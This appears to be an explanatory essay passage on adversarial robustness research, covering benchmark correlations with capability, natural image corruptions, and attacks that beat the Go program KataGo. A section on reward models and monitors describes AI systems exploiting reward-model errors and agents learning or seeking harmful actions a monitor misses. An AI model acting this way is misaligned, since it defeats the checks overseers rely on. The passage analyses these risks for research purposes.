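|---|---|
| Treats robustness as good whatever the system is for | 62 |
| Mainly restates the paper's conclusions or future work | 58 |
| Mentions no negative impact | 43 |
| Treats attackers as bad and defenders as good | 38 |
| Gives an example of how people might use the work | 36 |

Most statements gave no specific reason for the research. Those that gave an example mostly mentioned self-driving cars and health care, so safety was a common reason among them. Many of the 62 statements in the top row call robustness a prerequisite for safety-critical uses, but without explaining the connection. The statements also come from a single year of a conference that required them, and researchers may have written them in a hurry after finishing the work.

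The four researchers object to the assumption that robustness is always good. If a government uses face recognition to track protesters, the protesters may be safer if the system isn't robust, because they can fool it. Only 11 of the 88 statements clearly avoided treating robustness as a goal in itself, often by noting that its value depends on how people use the system.

### How broad should "safety" be?

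In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) count adversarial robustness as part of AI safety. In November 2023 they searched two research databases for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential works. They narrowed about 2,800 papers to 383 and sorted them by the type of risk each addressed. Adversarial attacks were the sixth most common of the eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, which mostly concerns natural robustness.

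Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that AI safety continues the engineering tradition that made aircraft safe. In their view, treating safety as mainly about human extinction excludes people who work on the failures of current systems. Their review shows that some robustness research has an explicit safety motive, but it can't show what share does, because they kept only papers that stated a need for safe AI.

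In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) propose reserving the term "AI safety" for research goals that can be separated empirically from general capabilities. Under a broader definition that includes everything that makes a system more reliable, nearly any improvement counts, and a company can advertise a larger model as a safety advance, which they call safetywashing.

This is a sensible rule for deciding what safety researchers should work on, since developers will pursue general ability anyway, but it is a poor guide to what prevents harm. A car that recognises pedestrians more accurately will probably hit fewer of them, even if the improvement came from ordinary progress in computer vision.

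### Do the tests measure more than capability?

Ren and colleagues checked whether more capable models also score better on safety tests. For language models, their method has four steps:

1. Run the models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and put the results on a common scale.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the 12 results that varies most between models. This gives each model a capabilities score. For 26 chat models, it captured 70.8 percent of the variation.
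3. Run the same models on a safety test, scored so that higher means safer.
4. Rank the models by capability and by safety, and compare the two rankings.

The comparison uses Spearman's correlation. For n models without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 2, 1, 4, 3 on safety, then Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6, or 60 percent. Identical rankings give 100 percent and opposite rankings −100 percent. Ren and colleagues call anything below 40 percent low. The tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average.

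For image classifiers, ordinary accuracy on ImageNet takes the place of the capabilities score.

| Test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Language questions chosen because they fooled earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Language questions with typos, paraphrases and similar changes | 65.5% |
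| AdvGLUE++ | Language questions with stronger word changes | 45.8% |
| GCG | Jailbreaks that end in a string of tokens found with gradients | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreak prompts that people wrote | −31.4% |
| PGD on ImageNet | Small changes to photographs, ε = 8/255 | −41.8% |
| TAP | Jailbreak prompts that another language model wrote | −42.8% |

A better score on ImageNet-A or ANLI is weak evidence of a specific advance in robustness, because a more capable model would score higher anyway. ImageNet-A also isn't a test of attacks in the usual sense, because its photographs are unaltered. AdvGLUE does contain altered questions, but scores on the original questions already had a 61.7 percent correlation with capability, so the alterations hardly changed what the test measures.

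Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on fixed tests are more likely to correlate with capability than scores on attacks computed separately for each model. This fits the image results but doesn't explain the jailbreak results, because those prompts also came from ready-made collections.

### What a negative figure means

The −41.8 percent correlation for PGD probably reflects a trade-off between versions of the same network, not a trend over time in which classifiers become easier to attack as they improve. Of the 64 models listed, 52 are versions of just four networks, nearly all adversarially trained with different perturbation budgets. ResNet-50 alone appears 15 times. A version trained with a large budget resists PGD better but classifies ordinary photographs less accurately, as Mądry and colleagues' network did.

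The jailbreak figures are also less certain than they look. Even with 26 independent models, a correlation of −31 percent would have a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −63 to +8 percent, and these models weren't independent, since eight belonged to one family, Qwen-1.5. A weak model may also appear safe because it can't follow a complicated jailbreak or write a useful harmful answer.

A low correlation with capability also doesn't show that a test measures safety, since a test that gave every model a random score would have a correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues accept this and use the correlation only to identify tests that mostly repeat what capability tests already show.

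Newer results have changed the sign of the correlation but not the main conclusion. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, measured capability with two knowledge tests and safety with 50 forbidden requests, each in three jailbreak templates. The correlation was +8 percent for 21 models from 2024 and 2025, and +34 percent for an expanded set of 41, with an interval from +3 to +60 percent. Capability may help a little against jailbreaks, but it is far from the whole explanation. After adjustment for capability, the developer accounted for roughly 57 percent of the variation in jailbreak rankings among companies with at least three models in the set.

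*Safety, or Just Capability?* also shows how easily a small sample can mislead. Scores on two other safety tests had a correlation of −64 percent across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +2 percent across 18 models. In a quarter of random samples of seven models from those 18, the correlation was at least 50 percent, positive or negative.

*PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of about 10 percent between a model's general quality and its safety. The benchmark measures how inclined models are to take harmful actions, not whether they resist attacks, so this result supports only the broader point that capable models aren't automatically safe.

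### Fog, noise and other natural changes

Most systems will encounter bad weather and faulty cameras more often than attackers, but researchers have studied these problems less. In *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) searched for work on robustness from 2012 to July 2021 and found 53 studies on natural changes to images. Nearly half of the papers they excluded were only about adversarial robustness, although they used no search terms about attacks. This supports Toner and Acharya's finding that adversarial examples dominate robustness research.

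Natural changes to inputs can seriously reduce accuracy. In 11 of the studies, image noise lowered it by more than 20 percent even with the proposed remedy. Most natural changes did less damage than attacks, but they can occur without an attacker.

Adversarial training could in principle help with both attacks and natural changes to the input, but there are reasons to doubt it. Natural changes often exceed any perturbation budget used in training. Salt-and-pepper noise, for example, turns scattered pixels fully black or white, far beyond an L∞ limit of 8/255. Drenkow and colleagues report that training on one kind of corruption preserves accuracy on that kind but not on others, much as adversarial training protects mainly against the attack used in training. The two kinds of robustness can also conflict. In one network modelled on the early stages of primate vision, removing either of two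 components improved its handling of natural corruptions but made it easier to attack.

Two measures that Taori and colleagues proposed in 2020 help to judge such cases. Effective robustness compares a model's accuracy on new, naturally different images with what its accuracy on the original test would predict from other models. Relative robustness compares its accuracy on the new images with that of the same model without the remedy. The two can disagree, as an invented example shows:

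| | Original test | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Network with ordinary training | 76% | 63% |
| The same network with adversarial training | 64% | 52% |
| Typical network that scores 64% on the original test | 64% | 50% |

The adversarially trained network's effective robustness is +2 points, meaning it does slightly better on new images than its ordinary accuracy predicts. Its relative robustness is −11 points, meaning adversarial training has made it wrong on 11 more of every 100 new images. Relative robustness matters more to someone choosing a vision system for a car.

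In their review, Drenkow and colleagues excluded papers that tested defences only against adversarial attacks, because without tests on natural changes to the input, we can only speculate about whether a defence also works against those changes.

Better resistance to attackers may not lower total harm, since the harm also depends on what a successful attack can do. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models contain much more knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon, with a correlation of −87.5 percent between capability and safety on the test they used. Suppose a developer halves the success rate of jailbreaks, but each success now causes three times as much damage. The same number of attempts then causes 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times the original harm, though without the defence the harm would have tripled.

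### Reward models and monitors

A different argument for robustness involves no human attacker. Developers often train an AI system with a reward model, a second network that scores the system's outputs roughly as people would. The score for an output x is

r̂(x) = r(x) + e(x),

where r is what people would think on careful reflection and e is the reward model's error. Training rewards a high r̂, and the system can achieve one by raising either r or e.

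If 10,000 equally good answers are scored with normally distributed errors, the highest-scoring answer will typically be overrated by nearly four standard deviations. Choosing the highest score therefore selects for error, just as Square Attack's random search keeps the changes that mislead a classifier. Gradient-based training searches much more efficiently than picking from a list. Ren and colleagues include in their survey the argument that networks standing in for human values must withstand this optimisation pressure, or they will guide AI agents in the wrong direction.

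Monitors have a similar problem. If a network monitors an AI agent for harmful actions and developers train the agent to avoid being flagged, the agent may learn to take harmful actions that the monitor misses. A capable agent might also look for such actions deliberately.

The argument gives little support to work on small perturbations. An AI system under training can produce any output, so, like a spammer, it has little reason to stay within ε of an original. Robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore a poor way to evaluate a reward model. Testing with adaptive attacks transfers much better because it is also based on the assumption that something will search for the model's worst errors.

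### Superhuman programs that lose to bad players

Greater ability does not necessarily produce robustness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) beat KataGo, the strongest public Go program, in more than 97 percent of games at superhuman settings. Go should have been a favorable case for robustness, because the programs play far better than any human, the rules limit what an opponent can do, and the programs learn by playing against themselves, so they always face an opponent trying to win.

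The adversary was a program trained only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights. The first version got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked 99.9 percent of the time when KataGo didn't search ahead, and training the adversary took 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

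The team then blocked early passes and repeated the training. The new adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and fail to detect that the whole ring was in danger of capture. The adversary still won 72 percent of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Training the adversary took less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary is a bad Go player and loses to human amateurs. It wins only by exploiting a specific weakness, which other leading Go programs share. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat several of these programs without a computer's help.

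### Attempts to defend KataGo

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Training on known traps.** KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions that contained the ring trap.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** The team trained KataGo against an adversary, trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo, and continued for nine rounds.
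- **A different architecture.** They replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case convolutional filters caused the blind spot.

The first two defences worked well against the attacks used in training, but all three failed against new adversaries. In the table, "search" means the number of steps KataGo's search takes before each move. The standard program plays at a superhuman level with about 64 steps, while the transformer needed 32,768 to match top humans.

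| Defence | New adversary | Search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known traps (December 2023) | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Known traps (May 2024) | Builds a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Final adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted from the original ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

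Training the separate adversary took less than 5 percent of the computation used to train the program it beat. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, which people easily recognise once someone has explained it. KataGo learned to counter the variations it saw in training, but this did not generalise to new ones.

The defences did have some effect. That same adversary won only 4 percent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps, so extra computation during play can stop some attacks. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation compared with finding it. They suggest that training on a large and varied enough set of attacks might eventually work, or that a defence could keep updating while an attacker is still learning.

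These results are strong evidence that very high average ability doesn't guarantee robustness. They are weaker evidence about general AI systems, which learn from much more varied material than self-play. A system that could reason about its defeats might notice that it kept losing in the same way, whereas the attacked copy of KataGo could not change.

### Will more capable models solve the problem?

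Some people expect models to become robust as they become more intelligent. A superintelligent system, they argue, would not mistake a ship for a frog because of a faint pattern. They may well be right about faint patterns, and the results for ImageNet-A and ANLI show that some weaknesses shrink as models improve. But the argument relies partly on the definition of superintelligence, which excludes any system that makes this mistake. It also leaves open how capable a model must become to be robust, and whether larger and stranger changes would still fool it.

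Attackers also gain from better AI. Ren and colleagues describe a race in which both sides keep improving, and point out that people still fall for optical illusions despite a long evolution. AISI found that a newer system took 40 times as much effort to jailbreak, which is encouraging, but the increase could come from greater capability, added safeguards or both. Equally capable models from different developers differ greatly in how hard they are to jailbreak, which suggests that deliberate work on safeguards matters.

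*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a companion article to *Safetywashing*, argues that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that scale won't solve. Resistance to jailbreaks currently qualifies because its correlation with capability is low. Ideally, researchers would find a training method that makes robustness improve automatically as models grow, then move on to other problems. The article warns that correlations can change. For example, scores on a test of truthfulness track capability more closely among current models than they did among weaker ones.

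Others accept that robustness will remain difficult but think that other risks matter more. Some argue that because nobody yet knows how to control a very advanced AI, it would be equally disastrous in anyone's hands, and stopping malicious users is a distraction. This is a better argument against focusing on malicious users than against working on robustness, because people trying to control such a system would probably rely on monitors and reward models that have to withstand pressure from the system itself.

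Robustness doesn't determine what a system should aim for. If a system has a harmful goal, making it harder to manipulate would not make it safer, and might make it harder to stop. Even a perfectly robust monitor would catch only the actions its designers had thought to classify as harmful.
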